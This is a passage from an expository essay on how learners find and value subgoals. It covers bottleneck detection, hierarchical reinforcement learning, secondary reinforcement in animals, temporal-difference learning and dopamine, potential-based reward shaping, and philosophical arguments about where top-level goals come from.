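In these experiments the researchers chose the doors as subgoals. To choose subgoals itself, a program needs a way to recognise good ones before it has solved the problem. One idea is to look for bottlenecks, which are situations that many routes have to pass through. A program can record its successful attempts and look for situations that turn up in most of them. It can also build a map of all the situations and the moves between them, and look for the narrow places in it.

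Betweenness centrality measures how much of a bottleneck each place is. The program finds the shortest route between every pair of places and counts how often each place lies on one. Suppose a doorway joins two rooms with four spots each, and every spot is one step from the doorway and from the other spots in its room. The eight spots make 28 pairs. The shortest route is direct for the 12 pairs in the same room, but it has to go through the doorway for the 16 pairs in different rooms. None of the eight spots lies on the shortest route between any other two places, so the program would choose the doorway as its subgoal.

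Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, offer a reason why people might choose subgoals like this. They suppose that people want short routes but also want to spend little effort on planning them. The cost of going from one place to another is then

cost = steps in the route + time spent finding it

and a good set of subgoals is one that keeps this cost low on average, over all the trips that someone might have to make.

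An open grid shows how a subgoal can reduce the total effort of planning and making a trip. One common way to find a route is to check every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until the goal is found. Counting the starting square, there are 221 squares within ten steps but only 61 within five. If checking a square takes as much effort as taking a step, a ten-step trip planned in one go takes up to 10 + 221 = 231 units of effort. A subgoal halfway reduces this maximum to 10 + 61 + 61 = 132. Even a subgoal off the direct route, which turns the trip into two stretches of six steps, reduces it to 12 + 85 + 85 = 182. Similarly, in the paper's example, someone walks from work to the post office by way of a familiar café because the route is easier to work out from there.

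They also found a case where a subgoal makes things worse. In that case, a program wandering at random will probably reach the goal without passing through the subgoal, so sending it to the subgoal first wastes time. This could not happen in Minsky's example, because the only solution ran through all four subgoals.

To test their account on people, they gave 806 participants planning tasks on 30 networks drawn at random from a set of 11,117. The participants' answers fitted the account better than two rival theories of how an ideal planner would divide up a task. In one of these, which Alec Solway and colleagues published in 2014, the best division is the one that gives the shortest description of the best solutions. But betweenness centrality fitted the answers best of all. This is good evidence that people favour bottlenecks, but weaker evidence that they calculate anything like betweenness,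 since that would mean working out every shortest route before choosing a subgoal.

### An algorithm that needs no map

*Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity* (Cheng and Brown, 2024) describes a program that learns to propose subgoals using only its memory of its own undirected exploration.

1. The program moves around at random and stores the order of the situations it visits.
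2. It looks for loops, which are places where it came back to a situation it had already been in, and cuts out everything between the two visits. If it went through A, B, C, D, B, E and F, it keeps A, B, E and F.
3. It takes one of the remaining situations as the start and a later one as the goal, and picks a situation between them at random as the subgoal. For a trip from A to F, this could be B or E but never C or D.
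4. It trains a neural network on many such examples, so that the network can propose a subgoal for a new pair of start and goal.
5. If the subgoal is still too far away, it treats the subgoal as the goal and asks the network again, until it gets one that is close enough to reach easily.

The second step has to change when situations never repeat exactly, as with camera images or positions in open space. The program then counts two situations as the same if they are within a certain distance of each other. If that distance is too small, the program finds no loops, and if it is too large, the program treats the whole path as one loop.

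Cheng and Brown score a subgoal in two ways. They divide the length of the shortest route by the length of the shortest route through the subgoal, so a score of 1 means the subgoal causes no detour. They also measure how far the subgoal is from the halfway point, with 0 meaning it is equally far from both ends. If the goal is 10 steps from the start, and the subgoal is 4 steps from the start and 8 from the goal, the route through the subgoal takes 12 steps. The detour score is then 10/12, or about 0.83, and the halfway score is (8 − 4)/12, or about 0.33.

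They compared the program with one that skipped the second step and one that picked subgoals at random from all the situations. On a random network and in a four-room building, removing loops gave the best detour scores. Leaving the loops in was somewhat worse, and picking at random was much worse. Removing loops still gave the best scores when they applied the network three times in a row. Adding the subgoals to standard reinforcement learning programs also made them learn faster to navigate a grid and to move a robot arm.

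The program finds its subgoals without reward or prior information about how far apart places are. However, it can only store places it has visited. Random exploration will soon cover four small rooms, but in a problem with 10^20 paths it would almost never come near the goal. Someone must also still give the program a goal before it can generate a subgoal.

### Why it helps, and when

Newell argued that subgoals let a program learn more from each attempt, and Minsky calculated that they leave it less to search. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out which kind of benefit matters in practice. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, push a block out of the way, or push a block to a target. In their main hierarchical program, a higher policy chose a position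 for the robot to head for every ten steps, and a lower policy learned to move the legs to get there. Programs of this type did well, while ordinary programs with a single policy made almost no progress.

The hierarchical program might have done better because choosing positions is easier to learn than choosing leg movements, or because heading for one position after another took the robot to more useful places. To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues also trained an ordinary program, with a single policy that chose leg movements directly, and took 30 per cent of its training experience from the hierarchical program. If the hierarchy had made learning easier, the ordinary program should have done worse. It did about as well on three of the tasks and only slightly worse on the fourth, provided that it learned from the rewards of several steps added together.

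Nachum and colleagues then removed the hierarchy. In one version, two ordinary programs took turns controlling the robot, one learning to earn reward and the other learning to reach randomly chosen positions. In the other, five programs all learned to earn reward, and control switched among them at random every so often. Each version matched the hierarchical program on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration.

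For these tasks, then, Minsky's reason for using subgoals holds up better than Newell's. Subgoals may still have helped with learning, however, because one of the two replacements still practised reaching positions, which is a kind of subgoal even if nobody chose it to serve the task. The robot also learned each task separately, so the experiment could not show whether skills from one task help with the next, as Nachum and colleagues acknowledge.

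Reuse is one of the main benefits researchers hope for. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists it along with better exploration and easier credit assignment. The survey covers programs that find subgoals from their own experience, from recordings of past behaviour, or with the help of language models, which can supply general knowledge about how to divide up a job. But according to the survey, it is still unclear what makes one division better than another, or which problems benefit from being divided.

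A hierarchy can never do better than the best policy without one, because single actions are enough to express any behaviour. It can only help a learner find good behaviour sooner, and it may keep the learner from finding the best behaviour, as the door options kept it from finding the shortcut. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors can skip learning to move its hand, but it may fail at a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. Finding the skill also takes computing time and practice. If the robot needs a million trial movements to find the skill, and the skill saves it 10,000 on each new task, it takes 100 tasks to make up for the practice.

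## How subgoals acquire value from the goal they serve

Dividing a task into parts gives a learner more to learn from only if completing a part brings some reinforcement. The Trainer in Minsky's 1961 design may recognise only a finished solution, in which case a good first half earns no reward. Minsky therefore proposed an extra device, U, that learns from the Trainer's past rewards so that the machine can begin to reward itself.

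U records which signals from the environment have often come shortly before a reward. When one of them appears again, U sends the machine a similar reward signal. If Carol's cup has usually filled soon after she got mud on the spoon, the sight of a loaded spoon will start to reinforce whatever she did just before. This process is called secondary reinforcement. Minsky noted that the signal could be quite abstract, such as a word of encouragement.

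Minsky then considered letting U learn from its own signals as well as the Trainer's. Once a loaded spoon sets off a reward signal, U can learn that an empty spoon in the hand tends to come before a loaded one, and then that a spoon within reach comes before that. The machine could learn a long chain of subgoals this way, starting from the last. He thought it might eventually manage without the Trainer if its early training was realistic.

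But this creates a feedback loop. If Carol looks at the spoon twice, the second look sets off a reward signal, and U treats that signal as a reward for the first look. The spoon becomes more rewarding although nobody has filled a cup. Minsky saw that the system needed something to stabilise it and warned that its values "may drift to a non-adaptive condition". He suspected that the same difficulty explained why experimenters had struggled to demonstrate long chains of secondary reinforcement in lower animals.

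### Working for tokens

Single links are much easier to demonstrate. *Payday for Primates* (Natural History, 1947) describes experiments at Yale that John Wolfe had published in 1936. The experiments used six young chimpanzees and a slot machine that released one grape for each white poker chip. At first the chimpanzees found the chips less interesting than toys. After learning to buy grapes, they scrambled for chips and stole them from one another.

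Wolfe then gave them a second machine, which released a chip whenever they lifted a heavy handle. Three of the four animals he compared worked about as well for chips as for grapes, and the fourth worked better for grapes. Some would work for chips that they could not spend until the next day. One of these animals, Moos, earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips before he started, he lifted it only 13 times. So Moos's interest in earning another chip depended on how many grapes he could already buy.

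What the chips could buy also mattered. In another of Wolfe's tests, yellow chips bought water and black ones bought peanuts, and the chimpanzees had gone 16 hours without food or without water. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, report that all three chimpanzees generally chose the chips for whichever they lacked, even though Wolfe switched between hunger and thirst every two days. In their own experiment, the tokens were small lamps that pigeons could light by pecking a key. Some tokens bought only food, some bought only water, and others, like money, served more than one goal because they could be exchanged for either. The pigeons earned more of the tokens that could be exchanged for either.

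Wolfe also scattered brass slugs among the chips. The slugs fitted the slot but produced no reward. The chimpanzees grabbed both at first, but within a few days they were leaving the slugs on the floor, and they did no work when the second machine dispensed slugs. Because the slugs had never produced a reward, this doesn't show what happens when a token stops producing one.

Researchers in Rome later tried that with six capuchin monkeys, which had been trading one kind of token for bits of peanut. The experimenter went on asking for a token every 15 seconds but gave nothing in return. All six eventually stopped trading. The quickest took 4 sessions, and the slowest took 26 and handed over 347 tokens in that time. When the monkeys could later choose among several kinds of object, they were usually slower to offer their old tokens than objects that had never earned them food. One monkey was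 rewarded again for its old token in a later experiment and soon went back to trading it.

Trader, a capuchin from the San Diego zoo, may be an exception. He sometimes offered a psychologist yellow chips that bought nothing, usually just after eating plenty of his favourite food. Natural History joked that he wanted to make a deal for its own sake. He may have been treating yellow chips a little like the white, red and blue ones that bought food he wanted.

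### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference learning does much of what Minsky wanted from U. The learner stores an estimate, V, of the value of each situation, and corrects the estimate after every action:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, r is the reward, γ is the discount and α is the learning rate. The prediction error, δ, is the learner's reward and new prospects minus what it expected. Botvinick and colleagues explain that this error also changes the learner's tendency to repeat the action. If Carol gets into a better situation than she expected, she becomes more likely to repeat the action that got her there, even before any reward arrives.

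Suppose Carol learns to fill her cup in this way, again with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9. The learning rate is 0.5 and all her estimates start at 0. Her first success changes only the value of having mud on the spoon, which rises to 0.5. On her second attempt, scooping takes her from a situation with a value of 0 to one with a value of 0.5. The prediction error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of holding the empty spoon rises by half of that. On the third attempt, the value of having empty hands also rises above 0.

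If she keeps succeeding, her estimates settle at the true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If full cups then stop pleasing her but she keeps filling them, the reward drops to 0 and her estimates fall as follows.

| | Empty hands | Spoon in hand | Mud on spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 success | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 2 successes | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After 3 successes | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After 10 successes | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
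| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 attempt after the reward stops | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 attempts after | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 3 attempts after | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 10 attempts after | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The values disappear in the order they formed, starting with the situation closest to the reward. The value of the situation in which she reaches for the spoon doesn't change during the first two attempts. A low learning rate would slow the decline further, which may partly explain why some of the capuchins gave away so many tokens.

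The decline also depends on Carol continuing to try. If she gives up after two attempts, the value of holding the spoon stays at 0.68, because the rule corrects only the values of situations she visits. A stored value can therefore outlast the reward it came from. A learner that can plan can avoid this. Minsky suggested adding a device that predicts the result of an action, so that the machine could apply U to situations it had only imagined. With such a device, Carol could work out that the spoon leads only to a full cup that she no longer wants, and leave it where it is.

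The rule also deals with most of Minsky's worry about feedback. U, as he described it, would send a reward signal every time Carol picked up the spoon, so she could keep herself happy by picking it up and putting it down. The temporal-difference rule subtracts the value she already had. Once the values have settled, picking up the spoon gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and putting it down gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. If two situations lead only to each other and neither brings any reward, each must have 0.9 times the value of the other, so whatever values they start with shrink to 0. This argument assumes a separate stored value for each situation. When a neural network estimates the values, correcting one can change others, and the estimates sometimes still grow without limit.

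### Dopamine and prediction errors

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected this rule with recordings from neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and movement. When a monkey got an unexpected drop of fruit juice, the neurons fired a brief burst. After a light or sound had regularly come before the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and the juice had little effect. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it was due.

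Suppose Carol has nothing to scoop with and expects no reward, so her situation has a value of 0. If someone puts a spoon down beside her, she enters the empty-handed situation, which has a value of 0.81, and the error δ is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. When the cup later fills, the reward is 1 and she expected 1, so the error is 0. If the mud falls off at the last moment and leaves her with no way to fill the cup, the error is −1. The error doesn't move back to any time before the spoon appeared, because she had no sign that it was coming.

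Later experiments have complicated the match between dopamine activity and temporal-difference learning. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* describes the error in this kind of learning as moving gradually from the reward to the earliest signal that predicts it. Early recordings mostly showed the dopamine burst fading at the reward while another grew at the signal, with little in between. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual backward shift in mice. That same year, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice fitted a different theory better, in which the animal works back from a reward to its likely causes.

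Rats also differ in how they respond to a lever that slides out shortly before food arrives. Some go to the lever (sign-tracking) and others go to the place where the food will appear (goal-tracking). Shelly Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever in sign-trackers. They found that the response to the food did not fade in goal-trackers, although these rats had also learned to expect it. Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, take such findings as evidence that dopamine may not signal prediction error in the way reinforcement learning theory supposes. They propose a modified temporal-difference model in which the cue also calls up a memory of the reward.

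So the claim that dopamine neurons compute exactly δ is less secure than it looked in 1997. Still, a signal that predicts reward can clearly come to produce much the same response as the reward once did, which is what secondary reinforcement requires. The rats that went for the food suggest that an animal can also learn what a signal predicts without the signal coming to produce that response.

### A separate reward for the subgoal

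So far, a subgoal has had only the value it gets from the goal. A designer can instead give the learner a subgoal reward whenever it reaches the subgoal, whether or not it then reaches the larger goal. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of making coffee. Adding cream brings someone closer to the first sip but isn't rewarding in itself. A learner with an option for adding cream would get a subgoal reward when the cream was in the cup.

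Learners of this kind keep two sets of values. In the version that Botvinick and colleagues describe, each option has its own values and prediction errors, and the subgoal reward affects only these. That reward teaches the learner how to add cream. Whether to add cream at all depends on the second set of values, which count only the ordinary reward. If the learner stops liking cream, it keeps the skill but has less and less reason to use it.

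Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked for signs of this second kind of prediction error in people's brains. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. The experimenters could move it so that the drive to the package got longer or shorter but the whole trip stayed the same length. In a later version, for example, a jump shortened the drive to the package from 395 pixels to 120 and lengthened the rest of the trip from 365 to 640, so the total stayed at 760.

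If the package has value only because it leads to the delivery, such a jump should cause no prediction error, because the delivery is as far away as before. If reaching the package also brings a subgoal reward, the jump should cause a prediction error, because that reward is now closer or farther away. For comparison, the experimenters included jumps that left both distances unchanged.

They first recorded electrical activity from the scalps of nine people. When the package jumped further away, a negative wave followed that resembled the usual response to bad news about reward. They then scanned the brains of 30 others and found that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the front of the brain, rose with the size of the setback. In a smaller scanning study of 14 people, the package jumped closer, and activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens but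 not the left. The nucleus accumbens often responds to unexpectedly good news about reward.

An alternative explanation is that people simply enjoyed picking up the package, in which case an ordinary learner with one set of values would produce the same errors. To test this, the experimenters showed 22 more people two packages at a time and asked which they would rather deliver. If picking up a package were rewarding in the ordinary way, people should have favoured the nearer one. They strongly preferred the shorter total trip, but the distance to the package made no detectable difference. This is a good test of the alternative, though it involved different people and no jumps.

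The evidence about where the brain computes these errors is weaker. Mas-Herrero (2019) notes that the first imaging studies, including this one, found errors about both rewards and subgoals in the ventral striatum, the area that contains the nucleus accumbens. But *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues) reports no effect in the nucleus accumbens when 30 people were scanned as the package jumped closer. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the region that had responded to setbacks, rose after these jumps too. This is easier to explain if the region registers that something about the subgoal has changed than if it registers whether the change is good. When a second experiment changed the prospects for the subgoal and the overall reward at the same time, the region's responses reflected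 only the overall reward. Together, the studies make it likely that people's brains track progress towards subgoals separately, but they don't establish that this tracking works as a reward.

### When a subgoal reward changes the best policy

Engineers often add the subgoal reward to the ordinary reward instead of tracking the two separately. This can go badly wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

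Under those rules, circling was a sensible choice. Suppose that each metre of progress towards a goal 1,000 metres away earns one point. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer on one half of each lap and moves the same distance away on the other half, so each lap earns about 60 points. The circling bicycle passes 1,000 points on its seventeenth lap.

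The same thing could happen with Carol's spoon. Suppose that she gets a bonus of 0.5 every time she picks it up. Picking it up and filling the cup then has a value of 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. But if she picks it up, puts it down and repeats this for ever, she gets

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.81² + … ≈ 2.63

so the best policy is never to fill the cup.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation a number, Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

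F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the learner gains when it moves to a situation with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that nearly all the terms cancel. Over three steps, with later rewards discounted in the usual way, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

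Each situation in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its terms cancel. If the task ends in a situation with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If it never ends, the discount shrinks the other term towards 0 and the result is the same. The total depends only on where the learner started, so it cannot make one policy better than another.

Suppose the potential is 0 with empty hands, 0.5 with the spoon in hand, 0.8 with mud on the spoon, and 0 once the cup is full and the task ends. Carol now gains 0.45 for picking up the spoon and 0.22 for scooping, but loses 0.8 for tipping the mud into the cup. After discounting, these are 0.45, 0.198 and −0.648, which add up to 0. She still gets the early encouragement, and filling the cup is still worth 0.81. If she picks up the spoon and puts it down again, she gains 0.45 and then loses 0.5, which the discount reduces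 to 0.45, so her net gain is 0.

For the bicycle, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance to the goal. Circling forever and riding to the goal would then earn the same total in extra rewards, and they would differ only in the reward for arriving.

Borrowed value has the same form. When an action brings no ordinary reward, the temporal-difference error is γV(s′) − V(s), which is F with the value as the potential. If a designer used the true values as potentials, every correct action in Carol's chain would earn a total of 0 and every mistake would earn less, so Carol could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew the true values would already have solved the problem, so in practice designers use a rough guess, such as the distance to the goal.

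Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if an extra reward does not have this form, then in some task every policy that is best with the extra reward earns less of the original reward than it could. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. In Carol's case, filling the cup would remain the best policy with any flat bonus below 0.19 for picking up the spoon, but working out that limit requires knowing the rest of the task.

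The theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner may never reach. A poor potential can send the learner in the wrong direction for a long time, and if training stops early, the learner may still be moving away from the goal.

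## The argument that success presupposes a goal

The spoon in Carol's hand borrowed its value from the full cup, and lost that value once full cups stopped pleasing her. Nothing in the process gave the full cup its own reward. Minsky never put his case against learning top-level goals from experience into steps, but it has roughly this form:

1. To learn from success and failure, a learner needs a test that tells successes from failures.
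2. The learner's methods come to serve whatever passes the test, so the test embodies a goal.
3. The learning changes the methods so that they pass the test more often. It doesn't change the test, so it can't be where that goal came from.
4. If the learner also changes the test by success and failure, it needs a further test to tell good changes from bad ones, and the same question arises about the further test.

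No learner contains an endless series of tests for success, so at least one goal must come from something other than the learner's own successes and failures. Even if two tests each revised the other, we would still have to explain how the pair started out.

This conclusion is hard to avoid, but it is narrower than it may seem. A child born with only hunger could later hold nineteen other goals for their own sake, and she would still fit all four premises if those goals arose as side effects of learning to eat. The strong reading of Minsky's claim therefore also needs an argument that such side effects never happen.

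### One rule with two tests

Minsky's formulas for success and failure are really a single formula:

p′ = qp + (1 − q)r

Here p is the probability of the action that the learner has just tried, and r is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The reward function supplies r. More generally, the learning methods described so far have the form

new policy = L(old policy, experience, R)

where L is the learning rule and R is the reward function. R is an input. The output is a policy, along with any values that the learner stores.

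Suppose Carol digs in the mud on ten afternoons. Each time, she fills her cup and gets her clothes dirty, one of the things her mother scolds her for in Minsky's story. As with the spoon, her probability of digging starts at 0.5, and q is 0.8. If R is "fill the cup", every dig is a success, and ten of them raise the probability to about 0.95. If R is "keep clothes clean", every dig is a failure, and the same formula lowers it to about 0.05. The mud and the digging are identical in both cases, so they can't determine which test the formula should use.

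Carol might care about both a full cup and clean clothes, with clean clothes counting w times as much. Digging then scores 1 and staying out of the mud scores w, so she should dig if w is less than 1. She could try to learn w by testing different values and keeping the ones that make her mother smile. With a strict mother, w would rise above 1. But Carol would then be judging success by her mother's smile, and the procedure wouldn't explain why she wants her mother to smile.

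In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada traces the problem to the general structure of machine learning. An objective function supplies the standard of success, and learning adjusts a model's parameters to meet it. In his example, an agent's reward function gives more reward for cheese than for grapes. The agent may pick grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to which food, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. Adding a second reward function for choosing among reward functions doesn't help, because the second one is also fixed. Sripada concludes that no agent of this kind is truly responsible for its bad actions, but his point about learning doesn't depend on that conclusion.

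He also considers a reply that compares goals with beliefs. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will come to agree after enough tosses, provided that neither began by ruling out the truth, so learners with different goals might likewise converge on the right ones. Sripada objects that the tosses change people's degrees of belief, which correspond to a learner's policy and values rather than its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy that makes one set of beliefs better than another, and no number of tosses changes that standard.

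Sripada claims only that learning guided by value can't change a reward function. The function can still change in other ways. Puberty, for example, gives people new wants that they didn't learn through success and failure.

### Hume's version

David Hume made a similar point about reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) connects this remark with people's ability to pursue almost arbitrary goals with great efficiency. One of his examples is Bruce Masters, who holds a world record for visiting 46,495 pubs. Masters could have used reasoning to work out which pub to visit next, but not why he should want to visit so many.

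Hume described the regress in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. When asked why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. When asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume thought that every such chain must end in something that people want for its own sake.

Hume's argument is about the reasons people can give, and it doesn't show when they acquired the want at the end of the chain of reasons. Someone may come to hate a smell after being ill, and be no more able to justify this than the man in Hume's example can justify hating pain.

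### Whether people learn this way

The argument about learning rules applies to people only to the extent that they learn by such rules. In a guide to reinforcement learning for philosophers of mind, Julia Haas (2022) thinks that they do to some degree. Besides the dopamine findings, she cites evidence that reward influences where people look, what they attend to, and even what they see. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people see the two images alternately. Rewarding one image makes it dominate, and punishing it makes the other dominate. Haas adds that reinforcement learning may be a useful model of decision-making even if the brain doesn't literally run its algorithms.

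Sripada argues more broadly that the same kind of learned value governs spending, movement, attention and deliberation. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026), he replies to critics who say that some routes to action bypass value, that very different mental systems don't share a single scale, and that irrelevant context affects people's choices. He answers partly by separating the scale people use to decide from the one they use to learn.

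Even if the critics are right about some actions, the argument still applies to whatever people do learn from reward. But neither defence shows that adults have the reward function they were born with. Haas deliberately leaves open how the mind comes to treat some experiences as rewarding.

### Three accounts of reward in people

In his May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx points out that reward plays two roles in the standard theory. It is a simple signal that updates the learner's stored values, and it is also what the learner is ultimately trying to get. It is hard to find anything in people that plays both roles.

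One proposal is that reward consists of innate signals triggered by things like rich food, sex and injury. These signals fit temporal-difference learning well and end the regress at birth, leaving evolution to explain the rest. The main difficulty is that this makes science and love mere means to more of these signals. If the signal itself is the aim, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. De Font-Reaulx notes that people regard such behaviour, for example compulsive scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can sometimes resist it.

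Sripada has a partial answer. In his example, someone with an innate liking for company and athletic skill follows the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father and friends, and in time the team itself becomes a source of reward. So people are born with a basis for becoming attached to things, not with a list of rewarding things. This makes the account more believable, but it also means conceding that people acquire new sources of reward during their lives, though on Sripada's view they do so through attachment rather than trial and error.

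A second proposal is that reward comes from progress towards goals, including goals that people acquire. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), begin with the observation that nature doesn't award points. An apple has a taste, and the animal has to work out what the taste is worth. They suggest that people represent desired states, which they call setpoints, and that

reward = distance from the setpoint before an action − distance after it

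Suppose someone is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Her distance from the setpoint is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces this distance to about 2.24, for a reward of about 0.93. A unit of food reduces it only to 3, for a reward of about 0.16. If she were 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, the two rewards would be swapped. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to goals such as becoming a lawyer. On their account, getting into law school is rewarding because it brings a student closer to that goal.

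De Font-Reaulx objects that this view leads to a regress. If people learn their ultimate goals, that learning needs a target, but the ultimate goals were supposed to be the target. Juechems and Summerfield also recognize a circularity, and admit that they "do not know how goals are computed". In standard theory, people choose goals for the reward they expect, but on this view the reward depends on the goals.

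They do suggest that people may work out some goals from simpler needs, take others from friends or advertising, and set some partly at random. Working out goals from needs produces only subgoals. The other two suggestions avoid the regress, because copying a friend's goal or picking one at random doesn't require a test of success. So the regress is a problem only for accounts in which people learn their goals by aiming at something.

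The experiments that Juechems and Summerfield cite don't show how people acquire goals. In one, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tracked how far each choice evened up the numbers, regardless of the total. This fits the idea that the brain tracks distance from a goal, but the experimenters had set the goal.

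De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, much as it uses the light reaching the eye to estimate how far away an object is. Suppose Carol gives even odds that playing with mud is worthwhile. She is 80 per cent likely to enjoy an afternoon of it if it is worthwhile and 30 per cent likely if it isn't. An enjoyable afternoon then raises her estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. If she then learns that a drug made her cheerful, and would have done so whether or not the play was worthwhile, her estimate goes back to 0.5. This explains why the pleasure button needn't appeal to her. Reflection can also change an estimate without any new reward, as when someone reads that a doughnut has 600 calories and wants it less.

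The main difficulty for this account is to say what basic value is and why a reward signal counts as evidence of it. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He thinks that nothing in the world has to correspond to it, just as we could explain the behaviour of a man who pursues holiness even if there is no such thing. But Carol's figures of 80 and 30 per cent still need a source, and she can't check them against experience unless she has some other way to tell whether the mud was worthwhile. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that if the signals mislead systematically, as when sweetness stands in for healthy eating, the estimates may never become accurate. So the regress returns, because the account still has to explain what makes enjoyment a sign of worth.

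His account also implies that nobody ever gets a new top-level goal, because the hidden quantity is always the target. Being scolded would only have revised Carol's estimate of that quantity. An account that combines innate signals with attachment leaves less unexplained, although Sripada offers only a first sketch of how attachment works.

### Could one fixed reward function cover every change?

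A defender of reinforcement can also deny that goals change, without any appeal to hidden quantities. Suppose Carol wants full cups until her mother scolds her, and clean clothes after that. We can add a marker m to the description of her situation, with m equal to 0 before the scolding and 1 afterwards, and define

R(s, m) = (1 − m) × R_cup(s) + m × R_clean(s)

where R_cup rewards full cups and R_clean rewards clean clothes. This function never changes. The scolding has merely moved Carol into a different situation, so there is no new goal to explain.

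Gershman, who studies agents that choose their own goals, grants that such a rewrite is always possible. Bowling and colleagues have a related result. If preferences over whole histories obey the standard axioms of rational choice, we can define the reward for each new experience as the amount by which it improves the history so far. But they note that calculating this reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent won't have.

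Sometimes a rewrite of this kind does explain something. Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, and it makes sense to treat hunger as part of the animal's situation rather than say its goals change at every meal. We can estimate hunger separately, for instance from the time since the last meal, and predict its effects. Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to treat a vegetarian's moral objection to a hamburger in the same way.

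We can't use Carol's marker to predict anything. If the scolding had made her love mud more, or start collecting buttons, we could have written a fixed reward function for that in the same way. We wanted to know why her mother's scolding replaces one goal with another and why, on Minsky's account, a stranger's doesn't, but the formula assumes that the switch happens.

The rewrite can also make the wrong predictions. Suppose a full cup earns 1 a day and clean clothes earn 3. Over ten days, Carol would earn 10 if nobody scolded her, but 28 if she were scolded at the end of the first day. If she were maximising R(s, m), she would go to her mother covered in mud to get scolded. A child who wants full cups would avoid the scolding, because it would end her cup-filling. We could avoid this result by choosing a function that gives 1 for whatever Carol actually does and 0 for everything else, but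 that function would only record her behaviour.

Gershman has practical reasons for separating the choice of a goal from its pursuit. With 1,000 situations and 20 possible goals, an agent that treats the goal as part of its situation has to deal with 20,000 combinations. Once it has settled on a goal, it has to deal with only 1,000, but it may stick with a poor goal for too long, as people often do. Gershman also contrasts choosing where to look for food with having a baby. An option can represent the choice of where to look under a single reward function, but having a baby may radically change what a person finds rewarding.

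### Whether reward can represent every goal

A separate debate is about whether the reward hypothesis is true, which would mean that any goal can be expressed as maximising total reward. David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021 that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this related claim about abilities from the reward hypothesis, which is about goals.

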